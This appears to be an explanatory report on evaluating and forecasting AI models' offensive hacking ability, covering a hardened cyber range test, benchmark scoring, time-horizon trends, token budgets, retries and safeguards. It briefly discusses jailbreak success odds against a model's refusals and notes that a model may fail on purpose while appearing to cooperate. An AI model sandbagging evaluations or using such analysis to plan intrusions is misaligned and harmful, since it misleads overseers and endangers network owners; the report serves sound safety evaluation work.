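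SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped to build the range, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate domains for the company's ordinary business, systems management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the machines run automated protection software. Many real companies have fewer protections, but a design review doesn't prove that a network has no way in. AISI also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

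The models began on a machine with network access but no login. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of one administrator's password. AISI gave them no guidance beyond this goal. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
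|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one reported in headlines, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run took almost three times as long. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would need a team of human attackers on the same network.

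The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would get twelve out of twelve about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be very high for an attack of this length, and at $168 a run an operator could easily afford a second try.

When the models met a service they couldn't break into by known methods, they formed a hypothesis about how it worked, designed an experiment to test it, and combined the result with what they had learned elsewhere in the network. They also built tools and repaired ones that failed. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. Familiar techniques are most dangerous to badly maintained networks, but a model that can do its own research also endangers well-maintained ones, because defenders can't close a route that nobody has thought of yet.

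AISI attached many qualifications to the result, and some matter much more than others.

The test's most important limitation is that a misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login, but AISI treats the starting position as one of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. So the runs are strong evidence that the models can take over a network from just inside it, and much weaker evidence that they can get in from the internet. The error is realistic, since real routers are misconfigured too, but the models were never tested on the range as designed. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

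The absence of defenders matters almost as much. The protection software could block some actions automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was there to notice an intrusion and respond. The models could therefore work for 15 or 40 hours without anybody changing a password or disconnecting a machine. The test can't show whether they would have stayed hidden or how they would have coped with defenders trying to stop them.

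AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation. These included Credential Guard, which shields login secrets held in a computer's memory. Switching them off may have left attack routes open that a real company would have closed. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, but this is a smaller concern because many organisations are a few months behind.

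The test network was smaller than a real company's, which could have helped or hindered the models. It had no cloud services, no staff to deceive and no forgotten old systems, so the models had less to search through but also fewer mistakes to exploit. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

The models ran without their cyber safeguards, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. AISI considers the results a lower bound, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve them. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time but might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

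### How uneven results affect a single rating

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were both tested on Zero Energy and all of Irregular's suites. How much Astra improved on Sol depends heavily on the test. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long attack scenarios, while the first three rows in the table come from Irregular's Atomic Challenges, which are short, well-defined tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
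|---|---|---|
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges (Irregular) | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs (AISI) | 0% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra improved only modestly on GPT-5.6 Sol in the network attack tasks, because Sol had left little room for a larger gain. The improvement looked far larger on Zero Energy, but that test is all-or-nothing, which exaggerates change. A model that reliably gets nine tenths of the way through a network scores zero, while a slightly better one that reliably finishes scores 100%. CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber are probably the best guides to the size of the advance, because neither model scored close to 0% or 100% on them. Astra's success rate was more than double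 Sol's on both.

Evasion did not improve, which fits the Zero Energy result, since a model that is mediocre at hiding can still take over a network if nobody is looking for it. GPT-6 Astra could still do harm on a watched network, because it succeeded at about half of the evasion tasks. But its gains on other tasks gave it no visible advantage at evasion, so a tester can't infer a model's ability to hide from its ability to break in.

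Irregular concluded overall that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then watched the same model take over a hardened network eleven times. The findings seem to conflict, probably because the two organisations mean different things by "hardened". A FrontierCyber challenge sets the model against a particular product, and the model fails if that product withstands the attack. A network contains many products, settings and accounts, and an intruder needs only one workable path through them. Zero Energy was also less secure than designed, because it had an unintended opening and was missing protections.

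Liu and colleagues report another case of diverging results, this time for GPT-5.5. Their AgentCyberRange, from Fudan University in China, has two parts. The first tests whether an agent can break in from outside, using 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities in total. The second tests whether an agent can spread after getting in, using 8 simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Some of these networks have decoys, antivirus software or a monitoring operator who reacts to suspicious activity. A separate program checks whether each attack worked, so an agent gets no credit for only claiming success.

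The researchers also varied how much they told the agent. At the hardest level of the web tasks, it receives only the application's address. At the middle level it also learns which pages are vulnerable, and at the easiest it learns the type of flaw in each as well. This is a good design because it separates finding a weakness from exploiting it, whereas most tests combine the two.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best of the six systems. Without hints, it solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. Hints roughly doubled its web score and raised its network score to 46.3%. Yet the same model had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in at least 2 of 10 runs. These results seem less inconsistent given how the tests are scored. In The Last Ones, the model needs to find a working route only once. AgentCyberRange rewards finding as many flaws as possible,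 so a model that finds one excellent way into an application but misses six others gets a low score.

A single flaw can be enough for an attacker to break into an application. If each of the 110 flaws counts equally, a score of 16.1% means the model found about 18, or slightly more than one for each of the 15 applications. Those flaws may be concentrated in a few applications, and not every flaw lets an attacker in, but even a score this low could be enough to break into many of the 15. For defenders who use the model to check their own software, 16.1% is the right measure, and it is a poor result because an attacker might find any of the flaws the model missed.

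These results make a single rating of "hacking ability" hard to defend. Averaging the six results in the table would give GPT-5.6 Sol 45% and GPT-6 Astra 75%, but neither number would describe anything the models can do. Rating a model by its weakest stage makes sense if it has to carry out the whole attack alone, because one failed stage can end the attack. But GPT-6 Astra's weakest stage is evasion, and a criminal group that already knows how to stay hidden could use the model for the other stages, so this rating would understate the danger. Rating a model by its strongest stage avoids that problem but puts almost every recent model in the top category.

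Rankings have a similar weakness. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and that only Claude Mythos finished. Simple scaffolding then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The ranking was correct for the models as first run, but it would have misled anyone who used it to decide which models were safe to ignore.

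Developers and governments still need categories to decide which models require stronger protection. OpenAI gives a model its highest cyber rating, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra's failure on every Elite challenge is evidence that it does not meet the first condition, but its record on Zero Energy is evidence that it meets the second. Two models could therefore receive the same rating for different abilities, and defenders would need the separate results to know which abilities to prepare for.

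## Can the capability of the next model be forecast?

A developer that waits for test results before preparing for a "Critical" model may have to hold back the finished model while it builds the protections. Knowing the rating in advance would let the developer start building them earlier. Developers can predict one property of an unfinished model very accurately, but that property is a poor guide to how well the model will hack.

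### What scaling laws predict

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its average prediction error, or *loss*, is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text and computing power used in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in efficiently used computing power cut the loss by about 11%. The pattern is regular enough that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

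A model's average error in predicting text is a poor measure of how useful the model would be to an attacker. Most of the text has nothing to do with hacking, so a model could get much better at exploiting memory errors while its average prediction error hardly changed. Success at a task also depends on what happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and the choice of scaffold.

Progress on actual tasks is uneven too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. So even a forecaster who knew the next model would be better on average couldn't tell whether it would complete a particular step of an attack.

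### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists tasks that small models failed and large ones could do, with little sign of progress in between. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If hacking skills appear this suddenly, tests on small models will give no warning of them.

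Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.5⁵, or 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore produces a score that stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. With partial credit, most of the jumps they re-examined became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

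This is a good reply to the claim that something mysterious happens inside large models. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks, because their success really is all-or-nothing. Four fifths of a password doesn't open an account, and an exploit that almost works usually crashes the program. Victims would see a sudden jump in successful attacks even if the model's underlying skill had improved smoothly.

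The reply does suggest forecasting by measuring the smooth quantity, extending its curve and calculating when full success will follow. For a sum, the obvious quantity is the share of correct digits, but there is no obvious equivalent when a model is searching for a flaw that nobody has found. Small errors in the forecast also grow large over a long attack, as in the earlier 32-step example.

The risk can also rise more suddenly for one network than for a whole country. A bank's network may be safe from AI agents until a new model comes out that can breach it. Across a country, agents would probably breach the weakest networks first and the stronger ones later, so the number of victims could rise fairly gradually. A national agency may therefore find forecasting easier than the bank's head of security does.

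### Time horizons and doubling times

Time horizons are the most common attempt to turn many all-or-nothing results into a smooth trend. Testers who use METR's method run a model on tasks of very different lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + (x/H)ᵇ)

Here *x* is the time a human expert needs for a task, P(x) is the model's chance of success, H is its 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. P(x) is a logistic function of the logarithm of *x*. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

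If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the forecast is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon today, *t* is the time from now and D is the doubling time.

AISI uses the 80% horizon and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models released at different times. Over a third of its task times come from timing human experts, and the rest are experts' estimates. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

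AISI revised its doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which changes forecasts considerably. The first estimate implies that time horizons grow 2.8 times in a year (2^(12/8)), and the second implies 5.9 times (2^(12/4.7)). Growing from a one-hour horizon to 40 hours, a working week, would take about three and a half years at the first rate and just over two at the second.

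Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. Starting from the 16 minutes of Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, the slower trend gives about 29 minutes seven months later and the faster one about 45. AISI's later analysis put the frontier at roughly two hours with the same token limit. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

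The 4.7-month figure was a fairly robust description of the past, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore doesn't depend on any one model, but the next model may still not follow it. AISI describes the exponential curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction.

The token limit affects the trend as well as the horizons. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. If horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit, they would double every 2.9 months at the higher one, growing about 17-fold in a year. The estimate also depends on how testers count runs in which the model cheated.

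### Other estimates

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, with tasks of half a second to 25 hours. The 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, doubled about every five months and was six minutes for the best models. Peters called the work a rough research note, and *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed single-shot evaluations among the earlier work's limitations.

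Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

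| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Apart from AISI's first figure, the estimates of recent progress agree well. The two Lyptus estimates show how much the result depends on the starting date. Progress sped up around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A line fitted to earlier years would have underestimated later progress, and another new method could make the current line obsolete too.

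The studies disagree much more about the horizons themselves. Extending Lyptus's recent trend back to mid-2025 gives a horizon of roughly an hour for the best models, but Peters measured six minutes. This tenfold gap equals about a year and a half of progress at Lyptus's rate, and different tasks, budgets and numbers of attempts could all contribute to it. So even if the doubling time were steady, we couldn't reliably predict when models will manage, say, a 40-hour task, because the date also depends on which study's horizon we start from.

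### When models run out of tasks

The fitted curve places a model's horizon at the task length where its success rate starts to fall, so it can't give a horizon for a model that solves every task.

AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Suppose a model tries six ten-hour tasks once each and solves them all. If *b* is 1, that result is compatible with very different horizons:

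| True success rate on ten-hour tasks | Chance of solving all six | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 10 hours |
| 95% | 74% | 48 hours |
| 99% | 94% | 248 hours |

The model's horizon could be a long working day or more than six working weeks. The data still provide a lower bound, but no longer an upper one. AISI keeps its token limit partly because, without it, the models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. Its newest published estimate is about 14 hours at the frontier with 50 million tokens. That is already longer than the longest task AISI listed for the suite, so the estimate relies on extrapolation.

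Longer tasks would help, but calibrating them is expensive because it means paying experts to spend days or weeks on each one. AISI has few human timings even for its six longest tasks. Replacing a test also interrupts the trend. According to noze, OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent flaws because the original no longer distinguished between models. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two versions can't be plotted on the same trend line. Another test, Zero Energy, went from too hard to too easy in a single model generation.

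One alternative to the time horizon that METR has reviewed is to compare what a model and a human each cost to reach the same result, which still works when the model is better at every budget. Xint's falling price for finding one browser flaw is a related measure. Prices help track how quickly an ability spreads to attackers with less money, but they can't be used to forecast a new ability, because there is no price to measure until some model can do the task.

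### How the forecasts have done

Official forecasts rely on intelligence and expert judgement as well as benchmarks. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to remain involved. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, so the forecast was far from ruling such attacks out. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

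OpenAI's models have since taken over the Zero Energy network without human help, in a laboratory test with no active defenders. This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, but it makes it much harder to argue that an advanced attack needs a skilled person at every stage. By December 2026, the NCSC was describing the change in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

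The 2025 assessment was more accurate about what attackers would do. It forecast that AI would strengthen existing methods and lead to more attacks on known flaws, rather than create new kinds of threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses exploited were new.

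That rise is also relevant to a bolder forecast. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would fundamentally transform cyber capabilities and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later NCSC announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had been under way for two months. The two statements are about different things, but a forecast can look wrong simply because victims and agencies take time to recognise what has happened. The Five Eyes forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because it didn't specify what a transformation would look like.

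*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written in April 2025 as part of the AI 2027 scenario, made a more precise forecast that AI would reach superhuman hacking ability during 2027. It defines a "hacking horizon" as the length of task that an AI solves in half of its attempts, measured by how long a top five-person team would need. AISI's horizons can't show whether the forecast is on course, because they are based on the time individual experts need. Still, nothing in the 2026 results suggests that the forecast was too bold.

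Most of the other forecasts that missed were also too slow. AISI's doubling times were too long, and Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". These misses all come from one burst of progress in 2026, so they are weak evidence of a permanent bias that would justify making every new forecast faster.

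The trends can reasonably be defended because they got the direction right in time to be useful. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, showed that success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from 9% in late 2023 to 50%, and that a model had completed expert-level tasks for the first time that year. The report gave readers who took it seriously several months' warning before Mythos Preview.

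The exact doubling time hardly matters for decisions that take years to carry out. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old systems should start now, whether horizons grow about 23-fold in that time, as on AISI's slower trend, or about 200-fold, as on the faster one. Deciding what protection its next model needs is harder for a developer, because the answer may depend on whether that model can do one particular thing, such as break into a hardened network alone. AISI says its trends can't show when a model will cross a particular threshold.

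NCSC has since made another forecast, which has yet to be tested. Its *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

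## Why does the same model score differently under different test conditions?

Any forecast of the next model starts from measurements of current ones, and those measurements depend heavily on how testers run the test. AISI estimated one recent model's 80% time horizon at about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort to get its best performance, which includes choices such as the token budget, the number of attempts, the tools and any extra training. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean that it lacks the skill, or that the testers stopped it too early or gave it poor tools. An attacker who gets hold of the model later can change these conditions and work without a publication deadline.

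### The token budget

Testers limit the tokens, time, money or turns (passes through the agent's loop) in each run to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025, these limits had little effect on hacking test results, because most models stopped making progress before reaching them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, found that newer models were still making progress when they reached the limits.

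AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also let the agents compact their history so that long runs would fit within the amount of text a model can process at once. The recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

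AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. If S₀ is the success rate at a budget B₀, and *g* is the gain per doubling, then

S(B) = S₀ + g × log₂(B/B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times as many tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so *g*, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. Gaining another 5.4 points would take a total of 100 million tokens, and 5.4 more would take a total of 200 million. The formula can hold only over part of the range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

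In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI then tested whether the effect was specific to hacking, using seven benchmarks and twelve models. They ran six of the models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. For hacking, they reused AISI's earlier runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and of five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network. Each model attempted each hacking task five times and each task on the other benchmarks ten times, with feedback on its answers in five of those ten runs. The gains in the table are averaged across models and measured from the highest limit that published results typically use.

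| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Some |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
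| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI capture-the-flag tasks | n/a | 50 million | n/a | All ten |
| The Last Ones | n/a | 100 million | n/a | Three of five |

The gains in software engineering are small partly because the usual token limits there are already high. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Raising the HealthBench budget more than 600-fold had almost no effect, perhaps because a model answering a medical question has no good way to check its answer. An agent trying to break into a machine, by contrast, can run its exploit and see whether it works.

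On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both stopped improving before they reached the token limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably lacked the skill to get any further, whereas Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve therefore shows that more tokens have stopped helping, but not why.

Newer models usually gained more from large token budgets, so tests with a low limit hide much of their progress over earlier models. McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible reasons for the larger gains: a newer model may solve tasks that earlier ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more consistently, or use fewer tokens. Newer models improved in all three ways on the capture-the-flag tasks, and the first two improvements were largest on the harder tasks.

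Testers who set a low token limit will miss success on long tasks first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a human expert needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so doubling the expert time multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. If testers had stopped every run at 10 million, they would have reported that no model, including Mythos Preview, completed it.

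### Repeated attempts

An operator can also spend tokens on starting again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 2% chance per try has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 tries and an 87% chance in 100, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. A tester who ran the task five times would most likely see five failures. The model needs 50 tries on average to succeed, so at $10 a try the expected cost of a success is $500.

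The formula is wrong if 2% is an average over targets that differ. Suppose an attack always works on 2% of companies and never on the rest. A hundred tries against one company would then have only a 2% chance of success, because every try would have the same result as the first. Trying once against each of a hundred randomly chosen companies would still give an 87% chance of getting into at least one. Repetition is therefore much less dependable for a spy who needs to get into one particular company.

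Whether an attacker can fail without consequences depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, distinguishes *non-stateful* from *stateful* targets. A non-stateful target can be reset or copied. For example, an attacker who has downloaded a program can study it on a private machine and fail repeatedly without the maker knowing. A stateful target keeps a record of what has happened to it, so it may lock an account or block the address that an attack came from.

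Wei and colleagues allow an attacker only one attempt at a stateful target, which is stricter than most real networks. Suppose instead that each failed try has a chance *d* of getting the attacker noticed and shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens gets in with probability

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With a 2% chance of success per try, the attacker eventually gets in 67% of the time if the defender notices 1% of failures. This drops to 17% if the defender notices 10% of failures, and to 4% if the defender notices half, which is only double the chance of success from a single try. GPT-6 Astra's middling result on Irregular's evasion tasks matters because more attempts are of little use to an agent that defenders detect easily. But if the victim runs software that anyone can obtain, the agent can develop its exploit on a private copy and approach the real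 network only once the exploit works.

The attacker also has to recognise success. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting new answers. Scores rose by 9 points when the models got no feedback and by 25 when they were told whether each answer was right. Attackers usually get this feedback automatically because, for example, a file either opens or it doesn't.

Splitting a token budget into several short runs helps more on some tests than on others, and it can lower a model's score. When McFadyen and colleagues used ten short runs instead of one long one, with the same total number of tokens, the average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three newer models did worse. The team didn't repeat this comparison for hacking, but on The Last Ones, a single run of 100 million tokens is long enough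 for a full attack, whereas ten runs of 10 million would all end too early.

An operator can also use several models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compares the best single model on each of 16 benchmarks with a mix drawn from 21 models at the same cost. Using several models cut the error rate by 54% on average, and allowing for several runs as well cut it by 82%, which would reduce a 20% error rate to under 4%. The benchmark categories it lists don't include hacking, where the gain may be a different size, but testing one model at a time would miss any such gain.

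### Scaffold and tools

Well before these token studies, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five kinds of improvement to a finished model: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. To compare them, the paper estimated how many times more computing power training would have needed to produce the same improvement. This ratio is the *compute-equivalent gain*, C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is what would be needed to train an unimproved model that matches the improved one.

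One example in the review is Toolformer, a small model that researchers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. This extra training took about 0.1% of the compute used for the model's original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had used more than 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts and mathematics. Most of the techniques in the review improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Laws that select models by their training compute would not account for such improvements.

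Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that inventors of a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. A large gain can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark. Several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, are now standard in AI agents, so an attacker can't gain much by adding them again. Even so, a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do, because later improvements can raise the score.

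A poor match between a model and its scaffold can lower a score without anyone noticing. AISI examined the records of 6,390 runs, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each tried 71 hacking tasks ten times. Three of the models used a tool in fewer than three quarters of their messages. Some stopped working partway through to summarise their progress or ask the user for help. The scaffold then prompted them to continue, which filled up their limited memory. Two models that AISI had set to reason at length hardly did so. AISI suspected that changing its prompts could have raised the rate of tool use, but the problem was not visible from the pass rates alone.

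### What a small budget can add

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve an agent without help from a human expert or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and 90 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. They set aside 54 tasks for practice and tested the agent on the other 36. On average, it solved 58% of these in a single attempt.

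They then tried five kinds of improvement:

- repeating the task from the start
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

Rewriting the instructions worked best. It raised performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to above 81%, using eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. It needed only one extra call to the model per attempt, and it beat plain repetition because each new attempt could take account of the last failure.

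The headline figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The 58% is the success rate of one attempt, while the improved figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so part of the increase comes from repetition alone. The model was also weak by current standards and the tasks were easy, so the 40% shouldn't be applied to a 2026 model attacking a company. The experiment does show that someone with very little money and no hacking expertise can raise a published score considerably.

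Wei and colleagues used self-training on just 33 successful runs, and the model improved on tasks it had never seen. Longer training on the same runs made it better on a single attempt at the practice tasks, but its attempts became more alike, so repeating them helped less. An attacker with only one chance at a live network might prefer the longer training, while one who can practise on a copy would probably prefer more varied attempts. Training and workflow redesign also take more work than the other methods, because the attacker has to collect practice tasks and keep retesting the agent.

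Developers also sometimes retrain a model without changing its name. AISI, for example, tested two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and a reader who sees both results under one name could easily attribute a difference in scores to the test conditions rather than to the model.

### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it. In AISI's 6,390 runs, one model spent at least 30% of its attempts repeating that it couldn't comply, often hundreds of times in a row. It usually entered the refusal as its answer. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve those tasks.

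Suppose a model refuses 30% of its attempts and succeeds in 40% of the total. If it refuses at random, its success rate when it does try is 0.40/0.70, or 57%. If it refuses the hardest tasks most often, the correction is too generous. Testers avoid the problem by switching the safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. (A model can also fail on purpose while appearing to cooperate, which is much harder to detect than an open refusal.)

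Results with safeguards off are more relevant for an open-weight model, or for an attacker who can reliably get around refusals. Results with safeguards on show what an ordinary customer can get in one try. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of jailbreaks. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 83% of the time. In practice, some jailbreaks probably work nearly every time and others never do, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. OpenAI can also see failed attempts and has broadened its monitoring of high-risk users, so a customer who keeps trying may face stricter refusals than at the start.

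### Attackers have budgets too

It's fair to object that a score obtained with a huge token budget exaggerates the danger, because attackers have to pay for tokens too. As Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains, a developer can spread the cost of training over everyone who uses the model, but inference costs money on every use, so at some point more of it makes the model too expensive to be worth using. The objection is stronger because each doubling of tokens brings only the same gain as the last. At 5.4 points per doubling, raising a success rate by 27 points takes 32 times the tokens.

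In hacking, though, 32 times the tokens may still not cost much. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 a run. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware victims pay their attackers more than a billion dollars a year. If each try costs $10 and has a 2% chance of success, an attacker breaks even on computing costs when a success is worth $500.

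Prices also fall, as they did for the browser flaw in Xint's trial. A gang may soon be able to afford an attack that only a government would pay for this year, so a test with a large budget can give early warning of it.

A large bill alone can also be misleading. Redwood Research distinguishes between a model that uses more computing power for the same work and one that takes on bigger jobs. Spending $1,000 on tokens is expensive for a task an expert could finish in an afternoon, but cheap for one that would take a month. AI becomes less attractive compared with hiring a person only when it costs more to do the same work.

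The objection is strongest where spending more money doesn't allow more attempts. If an account locks after too many wrong passwords, spending a thousand dollars on tokens won't unlock it, though that money can pay for more preparation beforehand.

### Reporting a curve

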